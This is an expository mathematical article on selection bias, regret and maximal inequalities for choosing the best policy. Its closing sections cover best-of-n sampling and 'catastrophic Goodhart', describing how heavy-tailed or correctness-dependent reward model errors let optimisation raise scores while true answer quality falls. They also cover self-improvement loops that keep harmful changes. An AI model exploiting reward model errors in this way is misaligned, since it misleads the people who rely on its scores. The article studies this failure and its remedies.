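# Bounding the value of the best policy in a class: maximal inequalities, covering numbers and Dudley's chaining

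## What is being bounded: the best value, the largest estimate and the gap between them

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which treatment to give a patient with certain symptoms or which advertisement to show a visitor. People who want a good policy usually have many candidates and only noisy estimates of how good each one is, and they pick the candidate with the largest estimate. That estimate is too high on average, because a candidate comes out on top partly by luck. Probability theory gives upper bounds on this average error, which depends on the amount of noise and the number of substantially different candidates.

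Three bounds are standard. The *maximal inequality* applies to a finite set of policies and grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The other two handle infinite sets and require a distance between policies. A *covering bound* replaces the infinite set with a finite net of representatives, so that every policy has one nearby, and *Dudley's entropy integral* combines nets of every fineness. All three bounds limit the expected supremum of the estimation errors. The supremum of a set of numbers is its least upper bound, which for a finite set is the maximum. Two other quantities are easily confused with this expected supremum.

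### Policies, returns and deviations

A card player draws cards one at a time and must decide when to stop. One policy is to stop at a total of 16 or more, and another is to stop at 17 or more. The player will pick from a set of policies called the *policy class* $\Pi$, which here contains these two. A run of a policy $\pi$ is one hand in which the player follows it. The *return* $R_\pi$ is the total reward from the run, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is random because it depends on the shuffle. The *value* of the policy is its expected return $V(\pi) = E R_\pi$, which here is the chance of winning a hand. It is a fixed number that the player does not know.

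What the player can get is an *estimated value* $\hat V(\pi)$, for instance the share of wins in 100 hands. The error of the estimate is the *deviation*

$$X_\pi = \hat V(\pi) - V(\pi).$$

Suppose both rules win half the time in the long run, and in a trial of 100 hands per rule, the 16-rule wins 53 and the 17-rule wins 46. The values are both 0.50, the estimates are 0.53 and 0.46, and the deviations are +0.03 and −0.04. The player adopts the 16-rule and expects to win 53% of hands from then on, but wins 50%.

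An estimate is *unbiased* if $E X_\pi = 0$ for every fixed policy, and a plain average of independent runs has this property. The noise can also come from sampling people for an experiment. In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026), a policy assigns treatments to people, $V(\pi)$ is the average outcome in the population, and the estimate varies with the sample. Another source of noise is a reward function that nobody knows exactly, such as a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights. This is a case of the random linear functions that *Probability in High Dimension* (van Handel, 2016) lists among the basic examples of a supremum problem.

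Now to the three quantities. The *best value* $\max_\pi V(\pi)$ is a fixed number, 0.50 for the card player. The *expected largest estimate* $E \max_\pi \hat V(\pi)$ is what the winning score would be on average if the player repeated the whole trial many times. The *expected supremum* $E \sup_\pi X_\pi$ is the average of the largest deviation, and the values have dropped out of it by subtraction. That is why one can bound it while knowing only how noisy the estimates are, without knowing how good any policy is. Since $\hat V = V + X$, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima,

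$$E \max_\pi \hat V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi V(\pi) + E \sup_\pi X_\pi.$$

### The largest estimate is too large on average

*Selection bias* is the amount by which the largest estimate overstates the best value on average, $E \max \hat V(\pi) - \max V(\pi)$. For unbiased estimates it is never negative. The usual proof runs through Jensen's inequality: if $\varphi$ is a convex function, then $\varphi(E Y) \le E \varphi(Y)$. The maximum of a list of numbers is a convex function of the list (average two lists entry by entry, and the maximum of the result is at most the average of the two maxima). Hence

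$$E \max_\pi \hat V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi E \hat V(\pi) = \max_\pi V(\pi).$$

A simpler argument gives the same result. The policy with the highest true value does not depend on the data. In every trial, the largest estimate is at least as large as this policy's estimate, so the average of the largest estimate is at least this policy's value.

Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the bias is exactly zero only when every truly best policy has the largest estimate with probability one. The bias is therefore positive if there is any real chance that noise changes the order at the top, or if two policies with independent noise are tied for the best true value.

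The gap can be large. Smith and Winkler (2006), as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, took three alternatives with true value zero and independent normal estimates with standard deviation one. The largest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Van Hasselt simulated a thousand advertisements, each with a true click rate of 0.5 and shown to 100 visitors, which is the card player's trial with a thousand rules instead of two. The highest estimated click rate exceeded the true rate by more than 15 percentage points.

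This bias is worst when the actions are equally good. When one action is clearly better, it usually has the largest estimate because of its value, so noise adds little to the maximum on average. In simulations with independent normal noise of standard deviation one, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a bias of 0.57 for two equally good actions and 0.20 when one is better by one unit. With 32 actions, the same advantage for one action reduces the bias from 2.07 to 1.16. With two actions and a noise standard deviation of 0.25, it reduces the bias from 0.14 to 0.0009.

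### Overstatement and regret add up to one quantity

Besides overstating the value, the player may pick the wrong policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the largest estimate. Its *regret* is $\max V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$, the value lost by choosing it instead of the best policy in the class. Regret is never negative, by definition.

The two losses are linked by a short calculation. The largest estimate belongs to $\hat\pi$, so

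$$\max_\pi \hat V(\pi) = \hat V(\hat\pi) = V(\hat\pi) + X_{\hat\pi}.$$

Take expectations and subtract the best value from both sides:

$$E \max_\pi \hat V(\pi) - \max_\pi V(\pi) = -\big(\max_\pi V(\pi) - E V(\hat\pi)\big) + E X_{\hat\pi}.$$

The left side is the selection bias and the bracket on the right is the expected regret. Moving the bracket across gives

$$\text{selection bias} + \text{expected regret} = E X_{\hat\pi} \;\le\; E \sup_\pi X_\pi.$$

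$X_\pi$ has mean zero for any policy fixed in advance, but $X_{\hat\pi}$ does not, because the noise affects which policy is chosen as $\hat\pi$. The last inequality is trivial, since the deviation of one policy is at most the largest deviation, but it is the reason to care about the expected supremum. Both terms on the left are non-negative, so a bound on $E \sup X_\pi$ limits the overstatement, the loss from a wrong choice, and their sum.

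Unbiasedness matters here only for the sign of the selection bias. If every estimate were 0.1 too low, the same policy would be chosen and its regret would be unchanged, but $E \sup X_\pi$ would fall by 0.1, perhaps below zero, and would no longer bound the regret.

A common version of the regret bound uses twice the largest absolute deviation. On any single data set, the regret is at most $X_{\hat\pi} - X_{\pi^*}$, where $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy, and the estimate can be too high for $\hat\pi$ and too low for $\pi^*$ at the same time. But $X_{\pi^*}$ has mean zero, so a bound on expected regret doesn't need the factor of two.

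We can work out every quantity for two rules with 100 independent hands each. The maximum of two numbers is their average plus half their absolute difference. When both rules have value 0.5, each estimate has standard deviation 0.05, so the difference between them has standard deviation 0.0707. If we treat the difference as normal, its mean absolute value is about 0.798 times that, or 0.056. The larger estimate therefore exceeds 0.5 by about half of this on average, or 0.028, and the exact binomial calculation gives 0.0282. The regret is zero because the two rules are equally good. In the other columns below, one rule is better, and a coin toss settles ties.

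| Values of the two rules | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value, $\max V$ | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| Expected largest estimate, $E \max \hat V$ | 0.528 | 0.560 | 0.602 |
| Selection bias | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Expected regret | 0 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Their sum, $E X_{\hat\pi}$ | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Expected supremum, $E \sup X$ | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

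The selection bias falls steadily as the gap widens. The regret rises to a peak of about 0.012, at a gap near 0.053, and then falls, because a wrong choice loses little value when the gap is tiny and becomes unlikely when the gap is large. The expected supremum barely changes, because it does not depend on the gap, and it equals the sum of the other two only when there is a tie.

The same identity appears in the literature on randomised experiments. *Valuing Winners* (2026) uses "winner's curse" for both $E X_{\hat\pi}$ and the selection bias, and notes that they differ by exactly the regret. A correction that makes the winning score an unbiased estimate of the chosen treatment's value therefore leaves it too low, on average, as an estimate of the best treatment's value, by the amount of the regret.

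If the player chooses a rule on one set of hands and scores it on a fresh set, the score is an unbiased estimate of $V(\hat\pi)$, which is at most the best value. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of the two sets and averages the scores, is also biased downward as an estimate of the best value, as van Hasselt shows. No estimator of the best value is unbiased in general, even for two normal distributions. Roughly, this is because a sensible estimator varies smoothly with the data, whereas the maximum has a kink where two policies tie, and we can't locate the kink without knowing the values. Whitehouse and colleagues face the same problem when they build confidence intervals for the best value relative to a baseline. They point out that ties are common in practice because some groups of patients do not respond to any treatment.

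Fresh data removes the bias that comes from selecting on noise, but it doesn't correct an estimate that is wrong for other reasons. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers policies scored by a predictive model of outcomes. If the model has systematic errors, the bias persists under sample splitting. The bounds on $E \sup X_\pi$ don't cover this kind of error because they concern noise around a correct mean.

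The average error over all trials can be small even when the error among accepted changes is large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves, measure each change and keep the one that measures best. Suppose there is a single proposal, which does harm of size $e$, and the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation $e$. The measurement is unbiased, but if the loop keeps the change only when it measures as an improvement, the mean error of a kept change is about $1.53e$, so a harmful change looks like a gain of roughly half its true harm. In the terms above, this is a choice between two policies, the old system (with a known value) and the new one, and $E X_{\hat\pi}$ is only $0.24e$. It is smaller because it averages over all trials, including the 84% in which the loop rejects the change and makes no error. A bound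 on the expected supremum limits this overall average, but not the error among the kept changes.

### Sub-Gaussian deviations and Hoeffding's lemma

To bound the largest of many deviations one has to know something about how often a single deviation is large. The standard assumption is that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal (Gaussian) variable. A mean-zero variable $X$ is *sub-Gaussian with variance proxy* $\sigma^2$ if

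$$E\, e^{\lambda X} \le e^{\lambda^2 \sigma^2 / 2} \quad \text{for every real } \lambda.$$

A normal variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies this condition with equality. The condition implies $P(X \ge t) \le e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ for every $t \ge 0$, and the same bound holds for $P(X \le -t)$. The variance of $X$ is at most $\sigma^2$ and can be much smaller.

The inequality implies that $X$ has mean zero, as Vershynin (2025) remarks in *High-Dimensional Probability*, so "mean-zero" is not an extra restriction. Because $e^x \ge 1 + x$, the left side is at least $1 + \lambda E X$, so $\lambda E X \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} - 1$. The right side of this bound shrinks like $\lambda^2$ near zero, so dividing by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ tend to zero gives $E X \le 0$ for positive $\lambda$ and $E X \ge 0$ for negative $\lambda$. A return that is always positive therefore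 can't satisfy the condition, though its deviation from the mean can.

Bounded returns always satisfy the assumption. *Hoeffding's lemma* states that if $Y$ always lies in an interval of length $b$, then $Y - E Y$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = b/2$. The proof in van Handel's notes bounds the second derivative of $\psi(\lambda)$, the logarithm of $E e^{\lambda (Y - EY)}$. This derivative is the variance of $Y$ under a distribution that reweights each outcome in proportion to $e^{\lambda Y}$. $Y$ stays in its interval after reweighting, and any variable in an interval of length $b$ has variance at most $b^2/4$, so $\psi'' \le b^2/4$ everywhere. Since $\psi$ and $\psi'$ are both zero at $\lambda = 0$, integrating twice gives $\psi(\lambda) \le \lambda^2 b^2/8$, which is the claim. The constant $\sigma = b/2$ cannot be made smaller, because a fair coin toss between the two ends of the interval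 has variance $b^2/4$.

When independent variables are summed, their exponential moments multiply, so their variance proxies add. The average of $n$ independent runs therefore has a sub-Gaussian deviation with $\sigma = b/(2\sqrt n)$. Steps *within* a run may depend on each other, as long as the total return stays in the interval. For the card player, $b = 1$ and $n = 100$, so $\sigma = 0.05$. This equals the true standard deviation of the average for a rule that wins half its hands. For a rule that wins one hand in a hundred, the true standard deviation is about 0.01, but Hoeffding's lemma still gives 0.05.

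The maximal inequality bounds the expected supremum by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log|\Pi|}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies and the logarithm is natural. With two policies and $\sigma = 0.05$, the bound is $0.05 \times 1.177 = 0.059$, about twice the true expected supremum of 0.028.

### Why the bounds need centred values

Banerjee (2021), in *Markov Chain Concentration with an Application in Reinforcement Learning*, states all three bounds for policies. This course report, posted in 2023, is mostly about how returns concentrate around their mean when the steps of a run depend on each other. The part on policies comes at the end, under the heading "Reinforcement Learning: A Hypothesis". Banerjee bounds $E \sup V_\pi$, where $V_\pi$ is the total reward of a run, written here as the return $R_\pi$. The rewards are non-negative, and Banerjee never subtracts their mean.

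As written, the formulas are false. If a class contains one policy, whose reward is always 1, the expected supremum is 1, but the maximal inequality gives $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 1} = 0$. The covering bound and the entropy integral also give zero, because a single policy covers the class at every scale. The maximal inequality also fails in less degenerate cases. If the card player tries two even-chance rules, each on its own independent hand, at least one wins with probability 0.75, so the expected largest return is 0.75. With $\sigma = 1/2$, the inequality gives an upper bound of only 0.59.

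The mistake is easy to make when reading van Handel's notes, which Banerjee cites. Van Handel defines a sub-Gaussian variable by subtracting its mean first, so a constant reward of 1 qualifies. The maximal inequality in the same notes places its condition on the variable without subtracting the mean, so the mean must be zero. For Dudley's bound, van Handel states the zero-mean requirement explicitly. He also observes that the theorem's other condition, which limits the differences between members of the family, already forces all the means to be equal. If applied to raw returns, the theorem would therefore cover only classes in which every policy has the same value.

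The repair is to apply the bounds to the deviations and add the best value back. For the maximal inequality this gives

$$E \max_\pi \hat V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi V(\pi) + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log |\Pi|}.$$

With one hand per rule, the right side is $0.5 + 0.59 = 1.09$. This bound is valid but useless, because no return exceeds 1. With 100 hands per rule, the right side is 0.559, while the true expected largest estimate is 0.528.

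## Finite policy classes: the maximal inequality and the logarithm of the number of policies

Suppose the card player tests a thousand rules instead of two, with 100 hands each. Every deviation is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.05$, and the player wants to know the expected value of the largest one. A crude bound replaces the maximum by a sum, since the largest of a thousand numbers is at most the sum of their absolute values. Each deviation has a mean absolute value of about 0.04, so the bound is about 40, even though no deviation can exceed 1.

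The sum works much better if one first applies a function that grows so fast that the largest term dominates all the others. The exponential is such a function, and it leads to the maximal inequality. If every deviation in a finite class $\Pi$ is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, then

$$E \max_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \log |\Pi|}.$$

If the policies have different variance proxies, $\sigma^2$ is the largest of them.

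### The proof: exponentiate, sum, optimise

Take any $\lambda > 0$. Jensen's inequality, applied to the convex function $e^{\lambda x}$, gives

$$e^{\lambda E \max X_\pi} \;\le\; E\, e^{\lambda \max X_\pi}.$$

The exponential is increasing, so $e^{\lambda \max X_\pi}$ is the largest of the numbers $e^{\lambda X_\pi}$. They are all positive, so the largest is at most their sum:

$$E\, e^{\lambda \max X_\pi} \;\le\; \sum_\pi E\, e^{\lambda X_\pi} \;\le\; |\Pi|\, e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

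The last step is the definition of a sub-Gaussian variable. Now take logarithms and divide by $\lambda$:

$$E \max_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This bound holds for every positive $\lambda$, so we can choose the $\lambda$ that minimizes it. The first term falls with $\lambda$ and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log|\Pi|}/\sigma$. Each term is then $\sigma\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/2}$, so their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log|\Pi|}$, which gives the inequality.

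For the thousand rules, the bound is $0.05 \times 3.72 = 0.186$. In Van Hasselt's example of a thousand advertisements with the same $\sigma$, the winner's estimated click rate was too high by a little over 0.15.

The bound grows slowly with the number of policies, rising from 0.186 to only 0.263 for a million policies. When returns lie in an interval of length 1 and each policy gets $n$ runs, the bound equals $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/(2n)}$, so reducing it to 0.05 takes $200\log|\Pi|$ runs per policy. Ten times as many policies add about 460 runs per policy, while halving the target to 0.025 quadruples the number of runs.

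### The tail version

A bound on the average leaves open how bad a single trial can be. For one policy, $P(X_\pi \ge t) \le e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. The largest deviation reaches $t$ only if at least one of them does, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). Hence

$$P\big(\max_\pi X_\pi \ge t\big) \;\le\; |\Pi|\, e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

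Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every deviation is below $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$. With a thousand rules and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.223. It holds for all the rules at once, so it holds for whichever rule the player picks, however the player picks it. If the best-performing rule won 70 of its 100 hands, the player can be 95% confident only that its value is above 0.477, which doesn't establish that it wins more often than it loses. If the player had tested that rule alone and seen the same 70 wins, they could be 95% confident that its value is above 0.578.

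Van Handel states the tail bound in a slightly weaker form that is easier to interpret:

$$P\big(\max_\pi X_\pi \ge \sigma\sqrt{2\log|\Pi|} + x\big) \;\le\; e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The right side is the tail bound for a single policy. A large class raises the level near which the maximum lies, but exceeding that level by a given amount is no more likely than it would be for one policy.

### The joint distribution

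The proof doesn't depend on how the deviations vary together, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations under any dependence. The bound would still be 0.186 if the player dealt the same 100 shuffled decks to all thousand rules. This makes the inequality usable in practice, where people often score all the candidates on one data set.

The drawback is that the bound cannot improve when the deviations move together. If all of them were identical, the expected supremum would be zero, while the bound would still grow with the size of the class. Equal correlation is an intermediate case that one can solve exactly. Standard normal variables with pairwise correlation $\rho$ have the form

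$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; Y_i,$$

where $Z$ and all the $Y_i$ are independent standard normals. The shared part $Z$ raises or lowers every variable by the same amount and has mean zero, so it contributes nothing to the expected maximum. What remains is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the figure for independent variables. At $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 0.316.

| Number of standard normals | Bound $\sqrt{2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}$ | Mean maximum, worst dependence | Mean maximum, independent | Mean maximum, correlation 0.9 |
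|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.95 | 4.86 | 1.54 |

The mean maximum of a thousand normals is greatest when, in every trial, exactly one of them lands in the top thousandth of its own distribution. Independent normals come close to this worst case because rare independent events seldom coincide. For example, if each of a thousand independent deviations exceeds some level with probability 1 in 10,000, the union bound on the chance that any of them does is 0.1, and the true chance is 0.095. Van Handel proves that for independent events the true probability is always at least 63% of the union bound or of 1, whichever is smaller.

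The remaining gap for independent normals comes from extreme value theory. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the classical result that the maximum of $n$ standard normals fluctuates around

$$\sqrt{2\log n} - \frac{\log\log n + \log 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log n}}.$$

For a thousand variables the subtracted term is 0.60, which puts the centre at 3.12. The fluctuations are skewed upwards, so the mean is higher, at 3.24. The correction shrinks so slowly that even for a million variables the bound is 8% too high.

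So a large gap between the bound and the true value usually comes from correlation between policies, or from a $\sigma$ that overstates the noise. Policies in a real class tend to resemble each other. If two rules differ only at one rare total, they win and lose nearly the same hands, but they still count as two policies in the maximal inequality.

### Counting the policies

Banerjee applies the maximal inequality to a decision problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and says there are "no more than SA" policies. But $SA$ is the number of state–action pairs. A deterministic policy picks one of $A$ actions in each of $S$ states, so there are $A^S$ policies if the choice depends only on the state, and $A^{SH}$ if it may also depend on the step. The logarithms of these counts are $S \log A$ and $SH \log A$, whereas Banerjee has $\log(SA)$.

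If returns lie in $[0, 1]$ and each estimate averages 1,000 runs, then $\sigma = 0.0158$. A problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has about a million stationary policies ($4^{10}$), for which the bound is 0.083, and about $10^{120}$ time-dependent ones ($4^{200}$), for which it is 0.37. With 40 policies, the bound would be 0.043.

One might hope that 0.043 is still true in practice, given how much the policies overlap, but it can fail. Suppose each run visits the ten states once, and the estimated value of a policy is the sum of ten estimated rewards, one for the action it takes in each state. Let the 40 estimated rewards have independent normal errors of equal size, scaled so that a policy's total error has standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest deviation belongs to the policy that takes the luckiest-looking action in every state. The largest of four standard normals averages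 1.03, and the error in one state has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, so the expected supremum is

$$10 \times 1.03 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}} = 3.26\,\sigma = 0.051.$$

This is above 0.043 and well below the correct bound of 0.083. The discrepancy widens with more states, because the true figure grows like $\sqrt S$ and the miscounted bound only like $\sqrt{\log S}$.

We can lower the bound by restricting the class. Suppose the card player's decision depends only on a total between 4 and 21. There are $2^{18}$ ways to assign "stop" or "draw" to those 18 totals, and with $\sigma = 0.05$ the bound is 0.25. If the player considers only rules of the form "stop at $m$ or more", with $m$ from 12 to 20, there are nine policies and the bound is 0.105. This restriction does little harm here, since a good rule probably has this form. In general, though, a smaller class may leave out the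 best policy, and we can't tell from a bound on the noise whether it does.

If each policy in a class can be stored in $k$ bits, the class has at most $2^k$ members, so even a class of neural networks stored on a computer is finite. The class of policies that choose actions at random with arbitrary probabilities is infinite, so the inequality gives no finite bound for it.

### Other tails

The proof needs a bound on exponential moments, which need not be the Gaussian one. Suppose $\log E e^{\lambda X_\pi} \le \psi(\lambda)$ for all $\lambda \ge 0$, where $\psi$ is convex and $\psi(0) = \psi'(0) = 0$. The same steps give

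$$E \max_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \inf_{\lambda>0} \frac{\log|\Pi| + \psi(\lambda)}{\lambda} \;=\; \psi^{*-1}(\log|\Pi|),$$

where $\psi^*(t) = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\{\lambda t - \psi(\lambda)\}$ is the *Legendre dual* of $\psi$ and $\psi^{*-1}$ is its inverse function. The formula has a simple reading. A single deviation satisfies $P(X_\pi \ge t) \le e^{-\psi^*(t)}$, so the right side is the level at which this tail bound has dropped to $1/|\Pi|$. With a thousand policies, one looks for the level that a single policy exceeds at most once in a thousand trials. In the sub-Gaussian case $\psi^*(t) = t^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which leads back to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log|\Pi|}$.

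The general form can give a much smaller bound for bounded returns when wins are rare. Suppose each of a thousand rules wins one hand in a hundred. Hoeffding's lemma still gives $\sigma = 0.05$ for 100 hands, so the bound is 0.186. A *sub-gamma* variable has $\psi(\lambda) = v\lambda^2/(2(1-c\lambda))$, which gives the bound $\sqrt{2v\log|\Pi|} + c\log|\Pi|$. By Bernstein's inequality, $v$ can be the true variance of the average, here 0.000099, and $c$ can be $1/300$. The bound is then 0.060, compared with an exact figure of 0.045 for independent rules.

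Heavier tails make the maximum grow faster. A lemma in *Norms of structured random matrices* shows that if the tail falls like $e^{-t^r}$ for some $r$ between 0 and 2, the expected maximum is at most of order $(\log|\Pi|)^{1/r}$. For $r < 1$ the exponential moments are infinite, so the proof integrates the union bound instead.

Sometimes one knows only that the $p$-th moment is finite. One can then raise the deviations to the power $p$ instead of exponentiating them, which gives

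$$E \max_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \big(E \max_\pi |X_\pi|^p\big)^{1/p} \;\le\; |\Pi|^{1/p} \max_\pi \big(E|X_\pi|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

The bound now grows like a power of the number of policies instead of its logarithm. This is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose we choose one policy out of $|\Pi|$ at random, give it the deviation $\sigma\sqrt{|\Pi|-1}$, and give all the others $-\sigma/\sqrt{|\Pi|-1}$. Each deviation has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, but the maximum is always $\sigma\sqrt{|\Pi|-1}$, which is about $32\sigma$ for a thousand policies.

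The next table gives the mean of the maximum of independent errors, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors in the last column have a tail that falls like $t^{-3}$.

| Number of policies | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

With ten policies, the three kinds of error are hard to tell apart. In a large class, the standard deviation of the estimates, which people usually report, predicts the largest error poorly unless one also knows something about the tails.

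### Best-of-n sampling

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a second model (the *reward model*) scores each answer, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The $n$ answers take the place of the policies, and the random variable is the score of a random answer minus the average score. If this variable is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, choosing the best of $n$ raises the expected score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. The card player's large maximum came from noise, but here the chosen answer really has the high score, so the gain is real as long as the score measures what the user wants.

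Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, sharpens this bound, and Mroueh and Nitsure present the result in a later version of the paper. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another: the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. To compute it for best-of-n, replace each score by its quantile $u$, the share of answers that score lower. For one random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so if no scores are tied the divergence is

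$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With ties it is at most this, under a technical condition on how answers relate to scores.

The other ingredient is an inequality for the mean score under any new distribution $\pi$ compared with the original $\pi_0$. For every $\lambda > 0$,

$$E_\pi r - E_{\pi_0} r \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

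This is the last line of the earlier proof with the KL divergence in place of $\log|\Pi|$, and the same choice of $\lambda$ gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For $n = 2$, the bound on the gain falls from $1.18\sigma$ to $0.62\sigma$, and the true gain for normal scores is $0.56\sigma$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the bound falls from $3.72\sigma$ to $3.44\sigma$, and the true gain is $3.24\sigma$.

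The improvement is possible because the answers are independent draws from one distribution, which the maximal inequality does not assume. The card player's two even-chance rules also meet this condition, so their bound drops from 0.059 to 0.031, close to the true value of 0.028.

The KL inequality holds for any training method, including reinforcement learning. A model with divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ from the original cannot raise the mean score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh notes that earlier experiments had found gains growing like the square root of the divergence, and attributes this to the inequality.

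### When the reward model's error has heavy tails

People who train a model against a reward model often penalise the KL divergence from the original model to keep the trained model close to it. If the scores are sub-Gaussian, a small divergence guarantees a small change in the mean score. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for heavy-tailed scores, whose tail falls more slowly than any exponential, some distributions have an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small divergence.

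The construction moves a little probability far into the tail. If a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, raising the probability that it exceeds a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ increases the mean score by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. For scores with $\sigma = 1$, the sub-Gaussian bound at this divergence would limit the gain to 0.024. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the extra score is nearly all error, and the true quality of the answers barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

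Best-of-n sampling cannot inflate the score so easily. For tails like $e^{-t^\theta}$, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the gain in score by order $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, the same growth as in the maximal inequality, and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. The bound does not guarantee a higher true reward, since even a modest gain in score can consist entirely of error.

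*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens to the true reward as $n$ grows, when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. The result depends on the tail of the error. For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, with true reward 1, and half are wrong, with true reward 0. To reach a high score $s$, a correct answer needs an error of $s-1$ and a wrong one needs an error of $s$. The proportion of correct answers among those with score $s$ therefore depends on how much rarer an error of $s$ is than an error of $s-1$.

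- With standard normal error, the larger error becomes ever rarer by comparison. An answer scoring 2 is correct with probability 82%, and one scoring 10 is almost certainly correct.
- With Laplace error of scale 1, whose tail is exponential, the ratio is constant. Every answer scoring above 1 is correct with probability 73%, and a larger $n$ eventually stops helping.
- With Student-t error with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, the ratio tends to 1. The probability is 75% at a score of 2, 60% at 10 and 51% at 100. As $n$ grows, best-of-n ends up no better than a random answer.

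The decline may come late, so a reward curve that rises up to some $n$ is no evidence about larger $n$. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward had clearly fallen by $n = 512$ when the errors were Student-t with six or fewer degrees of freedom, but it was still rising there with 30.

Light tails are not enough to rule out a decline, because the error may depend on whether the answer is correct. Yano and colleagues consider normal scores with a higher mean for correct answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. The best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best correct one, and accuracy tends to zero. Equating $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for the two groups gives a rough crossover at the $n$ for which

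$$\log n = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\Big)^2,$$

where $c$ stands for correct and $w$ for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the crossover is near 3,000 answers. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 it is near 7. All the scores here are sub-Gaussian, and the maximal inequality bounds the score gain correctly throughout.

Measurements so far fit this kind of dependence better than heavy tails, though the evidence is thin. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer. In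 one of the six, which used a Starling model of the same size, the highest-scoring of the 32 answers was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random answer.

The losses can be larger when $n$ is larger. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, which is harder and more varied, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. As a remedy, they trained a network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted the network's prediction error from the score, which penalises unusual answers. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at $n = 512$.

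*Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses the top scores for each prompt to estimate how heavy the tail is, and adjusts the selection to match. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, but the scores alone may carry too little information. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on $n$ would help, the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing (0.36, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction 1). A measure that also used the correctness of the top answers reached 0.98, and the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly reached 0.97.

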